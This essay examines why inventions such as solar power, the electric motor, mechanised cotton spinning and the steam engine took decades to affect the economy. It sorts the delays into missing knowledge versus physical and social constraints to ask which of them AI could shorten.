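# Why inventions take decades to change the economy, and which of the delays AI could shorten

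## What the lag is and how its causes can be sorted

The invention-to-impact lag is the time from the first working version of a technology to a measurable effect on output, cost or health. For many well-known inventions of the past two centuries, it lasted several decades. Most research on the lag, by economists, historians, sociologists and marketing scholars, is about diffusion, the spread of a technology among its possible users. But diffusion is only part of the lag. Before anyone can adopt a new device, somebody has to turn a laboratory prototype into a product that works and sells at a price buyers will accept, and firms may use it badly for years after buying it.

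The length of the lag depends heavily on which two dates it is measured between. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) gives dates for the stages of solar power. Physicists established the photovoltaic effect, using selenium, in the late 1870s. Bell Laboratories made a silicon cell in 1954 and a year later was using an outdoor panel to power telephone lines in Georgia. Germany's first commercial solar plants began feeding the grid in 1991, and German solar capacity first reached a fifth of its peak in 2009. If that level counts as wide use, it came about 130 years after the idea, 55 years after the prototype and 18 years after the first sale to the grid.

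The choice of end date matters just as much. If the lag ends with the first useful job, it was one year. First profit is harder to date because public subsidy paid for much of the German build-out, and the date depends on whether subsidies count. If the lag ends when solar supplies half of Germany's electricity, it isn't over yet. The change may never show up in national productivity figures, even if it shows up in the cost of power, because a kilowatt-hour from a panel does the same work as one from a coal plant.

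### How long the lag has been

Gross and colleagues collected dates of this sort for thirteen technologies. They started the clock at the first laboratory test of a prototype and stopped it when the number of units in use (for power stations, the installed capacity) first reached 20 per cent of its peak. The median was 32 years and the range 20 to 69. Nine of the thirteen:

| Technology and market | Prototype | First sale | Wide use | Total years |
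|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Cathode-ray television, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Video recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Cash machine, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
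| LCD television, worldwide | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |

The wait before the first sale and the wait after it each have a median of 18 years, so a study that measures only how fast buyers adopt a finished product misses about half of the lag.

Some of these figures are unreliable. The 69 years for the car surprised even Gross and colleagues, and the figure is so high mostly because of the measuring rule. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, the highest number in the data, and a fifth of that is roughly the 53 million they had in 1954. If the same rule had been applied in 1954, with 53 million as the peak, the threshold would have been about 11 million vehicles and the date would have been decades earlier. The threshold rose as population and incomes grew. For young technologies, the rule makes the lag look too short. German solar capacity has grown a good deal since the study,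 so the rule would now give a later year than 2009. The thirteen technologies also include LED lighting, at 24 years, although LEDs made up only 0.6 per cent of bulbs in British homes in 2016 and had not yet arrived by the study's own definition. Without LEDs the median is about 36 years. All thirteen technologies succeeded, so the figures can't be used to predict how long a new invention will take.

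The dates also don't show what caused the lags. Power generation took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for consumer products and other end uses. Gross and colleagues suggest this may be because power stations last for decades and engineers needed time to scale up the units, but they add that their research gives no clear reason for the difference. Products that replaced an existing one took 27 years, compared with 35.5 for products that needed a new market. With four or five cases in each of those groups, I would not rely heavily on either comparison.

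A much larger body of estimates answers a different question: how long after its invention does a technology reach a given country? Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, put the average at 45 years, across 15 technologies and 166 countries. Records of arrival dates are patchy, so they inferred arrival from the shape of the usage curve. An earlier version under the same title, Comin and Hobijn (2008), where the average was 47 years, sets out the method in full. In their model a technology is a stream of better and better versions. The first few add a great deal to what it can do and later ones add less, so use climbs steeply after arrival and then flattens. Write *t* for the current year and *T* for the year of arrival. After an adjustment for national income, the equation is roughly

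log(use) = constant + *a* × *t* + *c* × ln(*t* − *T*)

The last term has slope *c*/(*t* − *T*). With the common trend removed, the curve for a country ten years into a technology is therefore five times as steep as the curve for a country fifty years into it, so the arrival date can be estimated from the steepness. Comin and Hobijn first fitted the curve to American data, then kept those values of *a* and *c* and found the *T* that best fitted the data for each of the other countries. Subtracting the year of invention from *T* gives the lag. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they dated to an American steamboat patent of 1788, they estimated arrival in 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

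The method failed for almost a third of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology. In those cases the best fit put the technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, so Comin and Hobijn discarded them. This left few usable estimates for old technologies in poor countries, which probably makes the lags of poor countries look shorter than they were. The remaining lags vary widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies account for 54 per cent of the variance and differences between countries for 18 per cent. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later.

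*How Do New Technologies Diffuse* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the exercise to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years, ranging from 117 years for mechanical spindles to 2 for 4G mobile networks. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from inconsistent starting dates. The paper counts 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, but counts solar power, which has a lag of 56 years, from the Bell cell of 1954. It also starts wind power in 1978, with a large Danish turbine, while Gross and colleagues start it in 1957. Part of the acceleration still looks real. The mobile phone took 14 years to reach the average country, counted from the first call on a portable handset in 1973, while the telephone took 51 years, counted from 1876.

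A technology also has to be used intensively after it arrives before it has much effect on the economy. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* represents both steps with one curve, which late arrival shifts sideways and light use shifts down. The 2022 version covers 25 technologies. Using the same approach, Fink and colleagues found that once developing economies have a technology, they use it about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do. Comin and Hobijn's model combines all barriers to adoption, such as tariffs, ignorance and bad roads, into a single number, and they leave explaining why technologies take so long to arrive to later work.

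### Why diffusion is slow

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg listed several possible causes of the lag in *Factors affecting the diffusion of technology* (1972). The first versions of an invention are usually poor, and inventors keep improving them for decades. Users have to learn how to use the invention, and machine makers have to learn how to build it accurately and cheaply. Many inventions are of little use until somebody supplies complementary ones. Laws and institutions can help or hinder adoption. The old technology also improves, often because the new one threatens it. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, gives the usual example of the sailing ship, whose productivity rose rapidly during the nineteenth century as it competed with steam.

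Hall adds that at any moment, a buyer is choosing between adopting a technology now and adopting it later. Much of the cost, especially the cost of learning to use it, comes at the start and cannot be recovered. If the benefits are uncertain, waiting has value, so a sensible firm may put off a technology that would probably be profitable. The steady improvements Rosenberg describes give it another reason to wait.

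Complementary inventions matter most for a general-purpose technology, which has many uses, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) adopts four criteria from Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw: wide scope for improvement, applicability across a broad range of uses, potential for use in many products and processes, and strong complementarities with other technologies. Steam, electricity and the internet qualify, but so do many other technologies on published lists, and David and Wright worry that history is too short to contain so many revolutions. The concept is still useful for thinking about delay. Each industry had to develop its own inventions to use the electric motor, and American factories got their large productivity surge from it only in the 1920s, some forty years after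 the first commercial power station opened in New York.

### The sorting test

Rosenberg's list mixes causes that would need quite different remedies. We can sort them by asking how much earlier the impact would have come if someone had handed over a complete and correct design on the first day. "Design" here has to include the manufacturing procedure and the instructions for use, because otherwise the test would understate how much of the delay came from missing knowledge.

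The years that would disappear are due to missing knowledge. Some of the remaining years come from physical constraints, because people still have to build plants, wear out old ones, grow things or wait for measurements. The rest come from social constraints in rules, skills, organisations, habits or trust. The International Energy Agency (IEA) describes a social constraint in buildings, where misaligned incentives between landlords and tenants hold back demand for proven wall, roof and window materials. Designing a better material would not fix those incentives.

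Comin and Mestieri, in a chapter for the *Handbook of Economic Growth*, instead group the drivers of adoption under knowledge, institutions and policies, and demand. Their "knowledge" includes schooling and a country's earlier experience with technology. The test above would mostly put these under skills, a social constraint, because nobody can hand over a population's schooling on the first day.

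The combined-cycle gas turbine, a power plant that uses a gas turbine's exhaust heat to raise steam for a second turbine, shows how one lag can have several causes. Gross and colleagues date its invention to 1949 and the sale of the first large units, in Japan and France, to 1970. From 1975 to 1990 a European rule restricted the burning of natural gas for power. Britain got its first commercial plants in 1990 and reached wide use in 1995, 46 years after the invention. If an engineer in 1949 had received the full drawings of the 1970 machine, that could have saved at most the 21 years up to 1970. It would have saved fewer in practice, because someone still had to build the factories that make the turbines, and Britain's gas in 1949 was made from coal. The drawings would not have shortened the 15 years of restriction or the last five years, which were spent ordering and building plants.

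But the delays from different causes cannot simply be added up, because earlier knowledge can sometimes prevent a delay whose cause is social. If both the turbine and a supply of natural gas had been ready in the 1950s, British utilities might have built their plants before the restriction began, and the drawings would then have saved those fifteen years as well.

Every answer to the test is an estimate, because nobody can rerun history. The closest thing to evidence comes from countries that adopted a technology late, when a working design already existed elsewhere. Comin and Hobijn estimate that steamships had been in service for most of a century before Japan adopted them. For technologies invented later in the nineteenth century, after the Meiji restoration had changed how the country was run, Japan's lags fell to those of other industrial countries. This suggests that the earlier delays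 had more to do with institutions than with a lack of designs. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because much of what shipbuilders knew was in their heads, and a ship in a foreign harbour provided much less than a complete design.

A correct design does not come with proof that it is correct, so the people who receive it may spend years on trials before they believe it. The test has to count those years as delay from testing and trust, even though the designer would say that the knowledge was there all along.

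### Four kinds of missing knowledge

If the test indicates that a delay was due to missing knowledge, whether an AI could have shortened it depends on where that knowledge had to come from.

People could have worked out some of the missing knowledge from data they already had. The facts were in print or in somebody's notebooks, but no one had put them together. This is the most favourable case for an AI, because it would need no new measurements and would be limited only by how well and how fast it could think.

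Other knowledge requires experiments. Bell's engineers could not have fully predicted from the physics of silicon how a solar panel would withstand years of weather on a Georgia telephone line, so they had to test one outdoors. By choosing better candidates, AI can reduce the number of build-and-test cycles, in which people design something, make it, try it and learn from the result. Where the governing equations are well understood, it can also replace some cycles with simulation, but the remaining cycles take just as long.

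Production experience is harder to supply in advance. Rosenberg later distinguished learning by doing, in which manufacturers improve a product using what they learn while making it, from learning by using, in which customers get more out of it by changing how they run it. Hudson's *Learning-by-doing* quotes a passage in which the energy researcher Nemet looks for learning by using in the capacity factors of California's wind turbines (their actual output as a share of the maximum possible). Operators can record how a wind farm behaves only after it is built. An AI might learn more from each year's records than the operators did, and so reach a given cost after fewer units, but those units would still have to be built and run.

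Finally, some knowledge is particular to a place or a user. Hall reports that when the economist Zvi Griliches studied the spread of hybrid corn across the American Midwest in 1957, he found that when it started in each area depended on how quickly suppliers had adapted the seed to that area. The IEA similarly observes that makers of energy products keep tailoring them to customers after the first commercial sale. How far AI could help depends on the kind of local knowledge needed. Some of it, such as knowledge of soil and rainfall, is ordinary science if someone collects the data, while some is about people, such as how a particular workshop divides its jobs or what a nurse will put up with on a night shift.

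That last distinction matters for the proposal for a science-only AI, which would be trained and used only on science, engineering and mathematics and designed not to model human beings. Such a system could remove a large part of the historical lag, despite knowing almost nothing about people, if most of that lag came from missing knowledge that someone could have reasoned out or found with fewer experiments. But if most of it came from skills, rules, trust and the habits of particular users, much of the lag would remain even with perfect designs.

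## Redesigning the factory around the electric motor

Economists who write about general-purpose technologies use the electrification of American factories as their standard example of a long lag. It also suits the sorting test, because engineers argued about electric drive in print for more than thirty years, which left a record of what they knew and when. Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power and about four decades before the productivity surge of the 1920s.

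### Four ways to drive a machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructs the change from the engineering press of the time. In the older system, a water wheel or steam engine turned a long iron or steel shaft, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts connected this line shaft to shorter countershafts, and those to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Belts reached the upper floors through holes in the ceiling, which also let fires spread. The whole network turned from morning to night, even when few machines were working. If the engine or a shaft broke, a room or even the entire factory stopped.

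At first, factory owners replaced only the steam engine or water wheel with an electric motor and left every shaft and belt in place, an arrangement called electric line-shaft drive. In 1895, a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. Electricity was attractive because the power could be generated elsewhere, in this case at a dam upriver. Small workshops also saved money, because small steam engines wasted fuel, but in 1891 steam was still cheaper for driving the shafts in large plants.

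Group drive used several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, an early example, had 43 motors and almost exactly a mile of shafting spread over perhaps forty shops. A manager could stop one department while the others ran, and each shaft could run in whatever direction suited the building. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main block, a layout that would have been very awkward to serve with belts from a central shaft. Firms that adopted group drive typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal.

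Unit drive gave each machine its own motor, usually mounted on the machine itself, and did away with the shafts.

Electric driving saved coal, but this barely reduced a factory's total costs. Fuel or purchased electricity made up about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a unit of output, so a saving of a quarter lowered total cost by less than 1 per cent. Even the full expense of driving the machines, including engines, belts and the labour of looking after them, was probably close to a twentieth of total cost. Yet in 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent after they switched to electric driving, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Those manufacturers had chosen to talk about their results, so the average plant probably gained less, but even half that gain would have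 been worth more than free electricity.

The extra output came from changes that the shafts had prevented. Without shafts, a manager could place machines in the order they were used, so workers spent less time carrying work between them. Cranes could run overhead in any part of the plant. This mattered because getting work in and out of a machine often took longer than cutting it, as one engineer told a meeting in 1895. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area. Belts had also blocked the light and thrown grease around, and machines had run unevenly when belts slipped. A growing firm could now add a building without rehanging its shafts, which was the main reason the Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut switched, according to a case study of the company. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric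 drive even if it had used several times as much power.

### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures for American manufacturing, with both productivity measures set at 100 in 1879, date the change:

| Year | Electric share of drive capacity | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
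| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturing output rose by 64 per cent while hours of work fell by 5 per cent and capital grew by only 8 per cent. David and Wright estimate that total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by less than 1 per cent a year for some three decades before 1919 and by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s. Productivity growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen major industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where it had already been unusually fast in the previous decade. Labour productivity had grown by only 1.5 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914, so recovery from the war doesn't explain the jump.

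The timing is odd if the motor itself was the cause. The electric share rose by about 28 percentage points in the decade before 1919 and by 25 in the decade after it. Suppose that an electric plant needs a fraction *θ* less input per unit of output than a plant without motors, and write *s* for the electric share. Average input per unit of output is then

1 − *θs*

With *θ* at 0.3, raising *s* from 0.25 to 0.53 increases productivity by a factor of 0.925/0.841, or about 10 per cent. Raising it from 0.53 to 0.78 increases productivity by a factor of 0.841/0.766, also about 10 per cent, so the model predicts similar productivity gains in the two decades. In fact, output per hour rose by 12 per cent in the first decade and 72 per cent in the second, while output per unit of capital fell by 18 per cent in the first and rose by 52 per cent in the second.

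The economic historian David (2000) points out in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on TFP growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. The formula above gives the same result if *s* follows the usual S-shaped curve, but with these numbers the peak comes at a share of about 54 per cent. The effect is far too small to explain the difference between the two decades.

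Something other than the number of motors must have changed around 1919, most likely the way factories used them. David found that the surge of the 1920s was strongly associated with secondary motors, which drive individual tools and machines on the factory floor. Nobody collected figures on how many plants had unit drive, so Devine dated its spread indirectly, from the technical debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the electric utilities. The horsepower statistics provide further evidence of its spread, because unit drive needs several times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines. Drive capacity per unit of capital hardly changed between 1889 and 1919, then rose by 36 per cent in the next ten years and had nearly doubled by 1937.

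### What engineers knew in 1904

The idea of unit drive came long before its wide use. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding was telling manufacturers to arrange their machines in groups, with one motor for each group. In 1893 the owners of a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, accepted General Electric's bid, the most expensive of several, for seventeen ceiling motors that would keep dirt out of the air and sparks away from the lint. By 1895 some engineers thought every tool should have its own motor, but their colleagues called this view extreme, and most advised against it except for the largest machines. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, and one enthusiast expected it soon for very small machines as well.

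The choice between group and unit drive was still unsettled twenty-two years later. In 1926, F. H. Penney of General Electric told a machine-tool exhibition that it was hard to choose between them without knowing all the operating conditions. He thought individual motors were by then in the majority, at least in new installations.

Engineers who hesitated in the 1890s to give each machine its own motor had good reason to worry about the cost. Machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor only has to cover their average load plus a margin, while separate motors each have to cover one machine's peak load. Separate motors therefore often needed five to seven times as much total capacity, or 100 to 140 horsepower to replace one shared 20-horsepower motor. Owners recovered some of the extra cost by not having to buy shafts or build roofs strong enough to carry them,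 but unit drive usually still cost somewhat more to install.

If driving the machines accounted for about a twentieth of a product's cost, doubling that expense would have added 5 per cent. A manufacturer who expected 20 per cent more output from the same workers would gladly have paid it. The cost of the extra motors was a good reason to wait only if an owner could not raise the money, had work that would not flow much better in a new layout, or did not believe the figures. Owners who did not believe the figures lacked knowledge, even though the figures were in print. Motors also became cheaper as utilities spread alternating current, because the induction motors that ran on it were simpler than the older direct-current type.

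But engineers who knew that unit drive would win did not yet know how to build a plant around it. Machine tools still had pulleys and drive shafts made for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their models for individual motors, and the engineer F. B. Duncan argued that nothing would really improve until makers redesigned tools and motors for each other. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

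Engineers also had difficulty varying the speed of induction motors. The speed depends on the frequency of the current, which they had no practical way to vary. They never had to solve this completely, because manufacturers were switching to specialised machines that each did one job at a nearly constant speed.

According to the online reading guide *The Dynamo & the Computer*, which summarises Paul David's 1990 article on electrification, engineers saw the potential of electric power clearly by 1900, but factory architects and electrical engineers still had to work out how to build each kind of factory. They learned this one site at a time, only as fast as clients ordered new buildings. Many firms built factories, and their skilled staff often changed employers, so competitors soon picked up any better design, and the firm that developed it had little reason to spend money on another.

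In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company announced that it would lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free. According to Devine, the gains from unit drive were not automatic, and the company used engineers to help persuade customers of the benefits. It probably offered this help because manufacturers lacked the engineering knowledge themselves.

### Old plants, power supply and wages

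David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked and that owners could not profitably replace, rather than to a lack of designs. Group drive suited these owners because they could add motors to the equipment they had. The old engines and belts often stayed in place as idle capacity, which helps to explain why output per unit of capital kept falling until 1919.

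Judging by the capital figures, old plants seem to explain only part of the delay. Devine's index of capital in manufacturing was 386 in 1899, 716 in 1909 and 1,222 in 1919, so at least two-fifths of the capital in use in 1919 was less than ten years old. American firms were investing heavily while engineers expected unit drive to win. If most of that money had gone into plants with a motor on every machine, the surge should have begun earlier. Some of the new machines went into old buildings and had to take their power from the shafts already there. The index also includes inventories, which the war may have swollen. But even firms building new plants didn't always choose unit drive. Ford's Highland Park plant, where the assembly line reached its full development just before the First World War, used both systems.

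Power supply limited factory electrification. David dates the main technical components of a universal supply system, in which central stations fed factories over long distances, to 1902 or 1903. In 1909 manufacturers generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity on site, but by 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57 per cent of it. The real price of electric power fell by 1.3 per cent a year from 1892 to 1902, 6.8 per cent from 1902 to 1912 and 10 per cent from 1912 to 1920. David and Wright attribute the fall partly to large new power plants and partly to politics, since utilities largely escaped regulation by towns and could then raise capital for regional networks under state regulation.

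The fall in price alone probably mattered little. The price fell by 10 per cent a year for eight years, or 57 per cent in all, but power made up at most 3 per cent of total cost, so the saving was less than 2 per cent of that total. Availability was probably more important. Many small manufacturers could not afford a generating plant and had been renting shaft power along with their floor space. Once a utility's wires reached them, they could put up their own building and lay it out as they liked.

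Labour also became more expensive in the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe, which had exceeded a million people a year in the decade before 1914, stopped during the war, and legislation then kept it from resuming. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to general prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a reason to replace workers with machines, but that alone would have raised output per hour while lowering output per unit of capital. Output per unit of capital rose instead, and David and Wright show that industries with faster growth in labour productivity tended to have faster growth in capital productivity too. That pattern fits a better factory layout, which gets more out of both workers and machines. David and Wright think higher wages and factory redesign reinforced each other, because a plant with a continuous flow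 of work is easily disrupted and needs steady, experienced employees.

The economist Richard Langlois offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the motor. In a passage from his 2023 book *The Corporation and the Twentieth Century*, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he observes that TFP growth in the 1920s was spread broadly across sectors. He suggests that America's tolerance for creative destruction, the replacement of old firms and methods by new ones, may account for it better than electrification or the car. David and Wright take the same breadth, within manufacturing, as a sign of electrification, so breadth alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Differences between industries are more useful. David's 1990 analysis tied about half of the acceleration to how much secondary motor capacity each industry had installed, and a national tolerance for creative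 destruction wouldn't by itself explain why industries with more motors accelerated more. The association could still mislead, because industries with booming demand built the most new plants, and new plants had more motors and more of everything else that was modern.

### The French cotton mills

The electrical case lacks a record of individual plants, which would show whether owners were learning how to lay out a factory or only waiting for the old one to wear out. Such a record exists for an earlier technology, mechanised cotton spinning. In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020) collected French government surveys covering 340 mechanised mills in 1806 and 528 around 1840.

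British inventors had developed the machines in the 1760s and 1770s. Until then, spinners were mostly women working at home, each making one thread at a time. The new machines spun many threads at once and usually ran on water power, so owners had to bring the workers to the machines. Nobody had a standard plan for the building. The machines shook the walls, workers needed daylight to tend the spindles, and cotton dust caught fire easily. Above all, each machine had to feed the next at the right rate, and power had to reach every floor.

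For comparison, the study uses French metalworks and paper mills, which also adopted new British technology in the period. But these industries had worked in plants for centuries and could fit the new equipment into their existing layouts.

In 1806 a cotton mill at the ninetieth percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the tenth. By 1840 the ratio was 3.2. Average output per worker grew by a factor of about 2.3 over the period, which the study reports as 82 per cent because it uses the difference in natural logarithms. Most of the growth was at the bottom of the distribution. The study's annual rates imply that output per worker nearly quadrupled at the tenth percentile and rose by about 40 per cent at the ninetieth. In metalworking and papermaking, the whole distribution shifted upward.

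Most of the bad cotton mills closed rather than improved, and better ones opened. Only 5 per cent of the cotton mills operating in 1806 survived to 1840. The survival rate was 38 per cent for metalworks and 12 per cent for paper mills, even though the paper mills were measured over a period twelve years longer.

Juhász and colleagues found that in 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years were 58 per cent more productive than older ones. The gap stayed about the same after they allowed for the type of machine and the number of spindles per worker, but it had disappeared by 1840. If productivity had depended on owners slowly learning to run the machines, the older mills should have been ahead, since they had had more practice. Evidently, owners who built later could copy a better plan, while those who had built early were stuck with their existing buildings.

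The floor plans of 59 mills support this. Before 1820, builders made mills with up to seven storeys, in shapes from long and thin to square. After 1820, they settled on about three storeys and a rectangle about twice as long as it was wide. The sample is small, and records of large, successful mills were more likely to survive. But that bias should hide early failures and make the early mills look more alike than they were.

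Location also mattered. In 1806, mills near one of the most productive mills in France did markedly better than mills further away, but by 1840 this advantage had shrunk by more than four fifths. People seem to have copied their neighbours until the better methods were common knowledge, although the study doesn't claim to prove cause and effect.

Much of this delay was probably due to missing knowledge. The log of average output per worker rose by 0.82, while the log of output per worker at the ninetieth percentile rose by about 0.34. If the second figure measures how far the best practice advanced, nearly three-fifths of the average gain came from catching up with methods that some French mills were already using in 1806. Errors in the 1806 data would exaggerate that share by making the spread between mills look wider than it was, but giving every owner a good set of plans in 1806 would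 probably still have brought a large part of the gain forward by decades.

British mill plans would not have fully suited the French. French mills ran on water power for longer than British ones, stayed in the countryside and could reduce the risk of fire by having fewer floors. Owners would also have had to work out how to pay people, which a building plan didn't cover. Home spinners had been paid by the piece, but this made little sense when the whole production line set the pace. British employers took about two generations to develop a wage system that worked.

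### How many of the forty years a design would have saved

The French evidence makes it more plausible that American owners also lacked a plan for a new kind of factory, as well as a reason to scrap their old buildings. In 1883, complete plans for a late-1920s factory, including its induction motors, machine tools, floor layout and the turbines to supply it, would have saved American manufacturers the twenty years that engineers spent developing the supply system and the further years that architects and toolmakers spent learning on the job. The manufacturers would still have had to build the power stations and the factories.

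Britain's experience gives some idea of how long construction takes once the designs exist. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, contractors built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s British manufacturing was about as electrified as American manufacturing. David and Wright attribute this to Britain's advantage as a follower, which could avoid the pioneer's mistakes. Britain took about a dozen years, but its factories already had many motors in 1926. American factories had almost none in 1883, so twenty years is a more reasonable guess for how long America would have taken if the designs had been available then. In that case, the surge would have begun soon after 1900, and missing knowledge accounted for about half of the forty-year lag. This estimate could easily be wrong by several years in either direction.

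The same drawings would have saved much less time if they had arrived in 1904. The main components of the supply system existed by then, and engineers mostly still had to learn how to design the tools and buildings. Firms would have used the plans for new plants and left the old ones running. Because much of the capital in use in 1919 was recent, well-planned factories could have made up a large part of the stock by about 1914, bringing the surge forward by perhaps five years.

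Britain's experience also suggests that a copied design may raise productivity less than the original did. TFP in British manufacturing grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before 1914 but far below the American rate in the 1920s. British wages had jumped as well, so a lack of expensive labour doesn't explain the gap. The British economy had other troubles, including an overvalued pound and lost export markets. David and Wright also point to the workforce. American employers had long experience of managing expensive labour and could hire large numbers of high-school graduates who learned new routines quickly. In Britain, the old apprenticeships were declining and no new form of technical schooling had replaced them.

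## Improving and adapting an invention until it is worth adopting

The electric motor worked well enough early on, but manufacturers then had to learn how to build a factory around it. Many other inventions spread slowly because, for most users, the first versions were worse or more expensive than what they would have replaced. Farmers and mine owners who turned them down had good reason to. The delay lasted until engineers had finished developing the machine or adapted it to more kinds of work.

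### When a new machine pays

Take a mill owner around 1780 who is considering a steam engine. The engine costs *K* per horsepower to buy and install, and interest and wear take a fraction *c* of that price each year. Labour and repairs cost *m* a year. The engine burns *f* pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, runs *h* hours a year and uses coal at a price *p* per pound. One horsepower then costs, per year,

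*cK* + *m* + *pfh*

If the cheapest alternative, perhaps a water wheel, costs *A* a year, the engine pays when

*p* < (*A* − *cK* − *m*) / (*fh*)

The right-hand side is the highest coal price at which the engine is worth having. Halving the engine's coal consumption doubles that price, so engines become worthwhile further from the coalfields. If the owner already has a sound water wheel, *A* includes only the wheel's running costs, because the money spent building it can't be recovered. The engine then has to be even better to be worth adopting.

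Buyers also have to think about next year's model. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, a study of the farm tractor, derive the yearly cost of owning a machine whose successors keep improving. Leaving aside a term for running costs, their formula amounts to

*c* = 1 − (1 − *d*) / ((1 + *r*)(1 + *g*))

where *d* is yearly wear, *r* is the interest rate and *g* is the yearly growth in how much machine a dollar buys. With wear at 10 per cent and interest at 5 per cent, *c* is 14.3 per cent of the purchase price if nothing is improving. If *g* is 5 per cent, *c* rises to 18.4 per cent, because the owner's used machine must compete with better new ones. This puts a figure on the reason to wait that Rosenberg's steady improvements give a buyer.

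### Coal and the steam engine

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The engine was robust, but it had to reheat the cylinder at every stroke. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. From 1812, engineers in Cornwall combined Watt's condenser with high-pressure steam. They shut off the steam early in the stroke, and it kept pushing the piston as it expanded.

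Engineers of the time measured efficiency as "duty", the number of pounds of water that an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, collects the figures. A horsepower-hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds, so dividing 166 million by the duty gives the coal burned per horsepower-hour:

| Pumping engine | Duty (millions) | Coal per horsepower-hour |
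|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, before 1772 | about 5 | about 33 lb |
| Newcomen, as improved by John Smeaton, 1772 | 9.45 | 18 lb |
| Watt, early | 18 | 9 lb |
| Watt, mature | 26 | 6.4 lb |
| Cornish average, about 1821 | 28 | 5.9 lb |
| Cornish average, 1844 | over 50 | under 3.3 lb |
| Best Cornish engines, 1844 | over 100 | under 1.7 lb |

Engines spread much as the inequality suggests. Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann report in *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800* that builders erected 97 Newcomen engines up to 1733, and that the engine first became firmly established in the Midlands coalfields. Builders erected another 442 by 1774, including some at Shropshire ironworks, where the engines supplemented water wheels during droughts. They erected 479 of Watt's engines between 1775 and 1800, including a few in the south-east of England, where coal was expensive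 and there were hardly any Newcomen engines.

But in the same 25 years builders put up 616 more Newcomen engines. An engine that burned a third to a half as much coal was of little use to a colliery owner with plenty of cheap coal, especially as Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged a royalty of one-third of the fuel saving. Replacing a Newcomen engine as good as Smeaton's with a mature Watt engine cut the fuel bill by 64 per cent, but the total bill for fuel and royalty by only 42 per cent. This was still an excellent bargain for the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive because it came by sea from Wales. Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines there between 1777 and 1801.

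Cotton mills needed smooth rotary motion rather than the up-and-down stroke of a pump, so saving fuel was not enough to get engines into them. James Pickard patented the use of a crank with a flywheel in 1780. Two years later Watt patented an engine in which steam pushed the piston in both directions, and textile districts such as Lancashire began to buy steam engines to drive machinery.

### Engineers who published their results

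Watt's patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800, covered any engine with a separate condenser. Boulton and Watt refused to license it to Cornish engineers with their own improvements, such as Jonathan Hornblower, who had built a two-cylinder engine in 1781. Under the sorting test, this was a social constraint, because the law kept engineers from developing an idea they already had.

After the patent expired, Cornish mine owners stopped paying royalties and neglected their engines for some years. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report on the design, operation and duty of each engine, edited by Joel Lean, one of the managers. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built the first high-pressure engine of the Cornish type and let anyone copy it. The average duty had roughly doubled by the 1840s, and an 1844 treatise credited this to many small changes that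 were hard to attribute to anyone in particular.

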